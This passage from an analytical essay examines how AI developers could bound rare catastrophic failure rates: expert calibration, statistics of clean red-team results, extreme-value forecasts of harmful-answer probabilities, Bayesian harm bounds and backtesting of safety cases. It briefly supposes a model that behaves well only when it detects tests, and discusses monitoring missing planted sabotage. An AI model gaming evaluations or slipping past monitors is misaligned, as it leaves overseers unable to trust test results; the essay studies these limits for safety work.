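Testing whether any of these methods work requires calibration questions that resemble the real questions. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the best set often takes longer than coming up with the questions. They suggest describing the experiment that would settle the real question if it were possible, then looking for similar experiments that have already been done. For AI misuse, that might lead to trials in which novices attempt a dangerous task with and without a model, or to counts of how many outside testers get past a safeguard.

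Such questions are closer to the subject than questions about city populations, but they concern ordinary outcomes. An expert who predicts next month's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into how a model would behave if it were trying to escape control. Weather forecasters' skill at predicting the next day's temperature did not extend to five-day forecasts. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that experts who do better on the calibration questions might not do better on the questions of interest.

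The other obstacle is the number of questions needed. A common rule for the chi-square test is to have at least five expected results in every bin, which takes 100 questions for the bin above a 95% point and 500 for the bin above a 99% point. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months. If each included 25 short-term predictions with 99% upper bounds, the company would have 100 results in one to two years and 500 in five to ten. Predictions in the same report would mostly concern the same models and could fail together, so the real wait would be longer. By asking for 95% bounds as well, Anthropic could at least learn within a couple of years whether its experts had the same problem as the ice-sheet panel, whose 95% points failed 19% of the time.

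## Bounds that rest on test data instead of judgement

A developer that has run enough tests can calculate an upper bound on a failure rate without asking an expert. This works well for common failures, but for the rare failures that matter most in a safety case, the calculation needs further assumptions that experts have to supply.

### What a clean test result rules out

If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it passes them all, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability is 5%, since any higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. This bound is about 3/*n*, and the 99% bound is about 4.6/*n*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% bound is about 0.3% and the 99% bound is about 0.46%.

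Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). If a model gets a billion queries a day and one in 1,000 is a dangerous request of the kind tested, a failure rate of 0.46% on those requests means 4,600 harmful answers.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight sets of safety tests, the largest with 2,100 prompts. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass them all 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. Kaur finds that such tests have some value but are several orders of magnitude too small to rule out rare, catastrophic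 failures.

The tests are often not independent either. Test writers produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts count as about 290, and the 99% bound rises from 0.46% to about 1.6%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction.

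Kaur's example of unclear reporting is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can work out that 1.2% of prompts failed, but not what share of responses did, the figure that matters to users. Sampling each prompt only a few times can also hide failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of samples.

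Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives results under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest adds gibberish and answers to requests the model should have refused.

### An old limit in software testing

Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that safety requirements for software are often too strict for anyone to show that a system meets them. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) recalls that they started from a requirement that some critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years on one machine. If testers start with no opinion about the failure rate,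 then after any period without a failure, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is only about one half.

Running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote does not avoid the problem. Engineers would have to show that the programs almost never fail together, which takes about as much testing.

AI developers can test much faster, because a query takes seconds and thousands can run at once. A large developer could run the 46 million failure-free tests needed to bound a failure rate at one in ten million per query. But the sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets its limit at one in ten million per year. At a billion queries a day, a model meets that limit only if fewer than one query in about 4 × 10¹⁸ leads to a catastrophe. Showing this with 99% confidence would take 46 million years of ordinary traffic.

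Testers need fewer tests if they have other reasons to trust the system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method for self-driving cars that combines test miles with prior confidence in the failure rate. Suppose an expert is 90% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 queries, and the developer wants 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. Even under the worst distribution that fits the expert's statement, about 2,400 clean tests are enough, compared with 4,600 without the expert. The expert's opinion replaces nearly half of the tests, so an overconfident expert would again make the bound too low. The tests also have to use the version of the software that the developer releases.

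Better tests can also replace some of the missing tests. Kaur imagines a team of attackers that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall ninefold. Suppose a developer instead used a fixed list of prompts, and an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000. The developer would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. The developer can estimate the team's 90% success rate by letting it attack a model known to be unsafe, although Kaur finds that almost no developer reports the result. The 10% rate is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be safe.

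### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both get safe answers in testing, even though one has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and the other has a one in a billion chance.

They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier prompts. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the riskiest prompts

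ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. One prompt in *n* scores above the point where *S* is 1/*n*, so the forecast is

*ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value each time the prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should have at least 1.7%.

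To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances. In their main test, they measured the chance that each of four Claude models would give one specific harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they instead fitted a normal curve to the scores of all the test prompts, the forecast was too low 72% of the time.

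The straight line therefore gives a best guess at the worst case, not a 99% bound. A developer could add a margin based on past errors, as Shlyakhter did for physical measurements, but the margin would have to be large. The forecasts' average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some of those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use the same forecast and break its error into parts:

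forecast − actual ≈ *T* + *C* − *G*

*T* is sampling noise. *C* comes from curvature in the true tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. *G* is the error from a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, and it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in 100 million can break a model. A test set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these. A line fitted to that set would then not account for the 100 or so expected in ten billion queries.

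Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the chance that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of 5 to 246. Each factor is for the deployment size at which that model's forecast did worst, and the test sets had only 44 prompts, so a developer with more data might do better.

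The proposed solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it reduced the error 14-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it 3.2-fold.

Training for accurate forecasts can ruin a model or make it riskier. The first attempts on the toxic prompts improved the forecasts, but the models then replied to ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. In a run of the password game without the usual constraints, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A developer therefore has to check the level of risk as well as the accuracy of the forecast.

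### When tests differ from real use

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source. They did not study changes in how people use a model, or attackers who adapt to its answers. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the test prompts may still resemble actual attacks.

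Even if deployment queries resembled the test prompts on average, that would not be enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this by constructing deployment queries that match the test prompts except for two in every *N*, which are far riskier. As *N* grows, two standard measures of the difference between the sets shrink towards zero, but the riskiest prompt in *N* can still be worse than in the test set by any amount. An adaptive attacker searches for such prompts.

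Testing is even less informative if a model can detect tests. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 2% chance that a model behaves well only during tests. Such a model passes every test, so a million clean results cannot lower the 2%. They may raise it slightly, because they rule out models that misbehave openly. The developer has a very tight bound on misbehaviour during tests, but its bound on misbehaviour in use still depends on the expert's 2%.

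### A bound from the most cautious theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound on the probability that a single action causes harm, which a system would calculate before an AI takes the action. The system considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which the system raises or lowers depending on how well the theory predicts its observations.

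Averaging the theories' predictions would let a confident majority outvote the one theory that is right. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest prediction of harm from any theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by weight and count a theory as plausible if it has at least a share *α* of the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. They prove that the resulting bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − *δ*, provided that

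*α* < *δ* × (prior weight of the true theory)

Suppose three theories remain.

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 0.35%. If the true theory has a prior weight of 10%, 90% confidence requires *α* below 0.01. The system can then choose 0.009, which excludes theory C and gives a bound of 2%. For 99% confidence, *α* must be below 0.001, so C counts as plausible and the bound is 60%. If the prior weight is 1%, the bound is 60% even at 90% confidence. The bound therefore depends heavily on the prior weight of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is.

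Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game that had ten possible actions and ended in an explosion if the reward went above a threshold. With a very small *α*, the system blocked nearly every action. With a large *α*, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of an explosion. Overall, it still usually overestimated risk, because it was cautious about less dangerous actions. The banks' loss limits had a similar flaw, because they looked cautious on most days but failed in the crisis.

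*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on this proof, objects that the bound guarantees nothing unless the true theory is among those the system considers. A developer would already need most of the knowledge that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary to confirm that an adequate theory is included. Bengio and colleagues openly state this condition, and add that if the observations are independent, the weights settle on the theories closest to the truth even when the true one is missing. But a theory can predict ordinary events well and still be wrong about a rare harm. A missing theory then has the same effect as an accident sequence missing from a reactor's risk assessment.

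### Stating ignorance separately

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) questions whether experts should give a single probability at all. Lohn uses the example of a die with only three of its six sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The visible star is evidence for one side in six, a share Lohn calls the Belief. The blanks rule out two sides, so up to four in six could have stars, a share Lohn calls the Plausibility. Someone who has to give a probability might say one in three, based on the visible sides. If all six sides were visible, the three figures would be the same.

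For an AI catastrophe, an expert would give three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence that it will happen, the strength of the evidence that it won't, and the extent of the expert's ignorance. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives a probability. One expert might answer 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and another 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Both answers give a probability of 25%, but the first expert claims to know everything relevant and the second almost nothing. A safety case that reports only the 25% leaves out this difference.

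Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both treat the rest as unknown, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both instead count the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule is a weakness, and that experts would still be guessing at the numbers.

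The second expert's Plausibility is 99.7%, so no developer could release a model under a limit on that figure, even though Plausibility looks like the natural upper bound for a safety case. The expert's range, from 0.1% to 99.7%, is also so wide that outcomes could never show whether the judgement behind it was good. Lohn's practical proposal is only that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

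### A scheme for backtesting safety cases

Nobody can score a bound on catastrophe, but a developer could publish bounds on smaller, more frequent outcomes with each safety case. Before releasing a model, the staff who wrote the safety case would give 95% and 99% upper bounds on quantities such as these:

- the share of outside testers' attacks that get past the safeguards in the first month
- the highest score that anyone outside the company gets from the model on a named test of dangerous abilities within six months
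- the longest time that a serious case of misuse goes unnoticed during a quarter
- the share of planted sabotage attempts that the company's monitoring misses
- the highest elicitation probability in a fresh sample of 100,000 real prompts
- the largest loss that a customer reports from a single mistake by an AI agent

Most of these test an assumption behind the bound on catastrophe, such as how well monitoring works. A bad record would be a strong reason to distrust that bound, though a good one would not prove it right.

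The table shows how many outcomes a scorekeeper needs for about an 80% chance of detecting bounds that are too low, assuming the outcomes are independent.

| The "99%" bounds really hold | Outcomes needed | Raise the alarm at | False alarms if the bounds are correct | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 30 | 2 exceedances | 3.6% | 82% |
| 95% of the time | 110 | 4 exceedances | 2.5% | 81% |
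| 98% of the time | 920 | 15 exceedances | 4.7% | 82% |

A large error therefore shows up quickly. It takes 30 predictions to detect that 99% bounds are really 90% bounds, so if each risk report included 25, two reports would be more than enough. If the predictions in a report are correlated at 0.1, Kaur's rough correction raises the number needed to about 100, or four reports.

Showing that a bound is good takes many more outcomes than showing that it is bad. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, uses a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate to classify each promised rate as "kept", "broken" or "undetermined". By that standard, three exceedances in 50 outcomes would be enough to call a 99% promise broken, but calling it kept would take at least 368 outcomes with no exceedances. If a developer's 99% bounds failed exactly 1% of the time, they would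 almost always remain undetermined.

A developer could avoid exceedances by setting absurdly high bounds, so the score should also penalise those. For a 99% bound *b* and an outcome *x*, a suitable penalty is

0.01 × (*b* − *x*) if *x* is below *b*, and 0.99 × (*x* − *b*) if *x* is above it

The correct 99% bound gives the lowest average penalty. If the purchasing agent's owner sets a bound of $10 million and the loss is $4 million, the penalty is $60,000. If the loss is $12 million, the penalty is $1.98 million. With a bound of $200 million, the penalty for the same $4 million loss would be $1.96 million. Unlike the count in a bank's backtest, the penalty also reflects how far a loss exceeds the bound.

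An independent body should score the developer's bounds. Kaur recommends that developers register their tests and decision rules in advance, and that independent bodies hold hidden test sets and judge whether the tests support the developers' claims. METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could do the same for these bounds. The independent body would choose most of the questions, since a developer could otherwise pick easy ones. It would also hold the developer's answers until the outcomes were known.

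It would also need access to incident records, which only the developer has, and the right to publish the count without a veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's review. AI developers face no penalty like the banks' higher capital requirements, but if a developer's earlier "99%" bounds had held only 90% of the time, a reviewer could treat a "99%" in the developer's next safety case as 90%.
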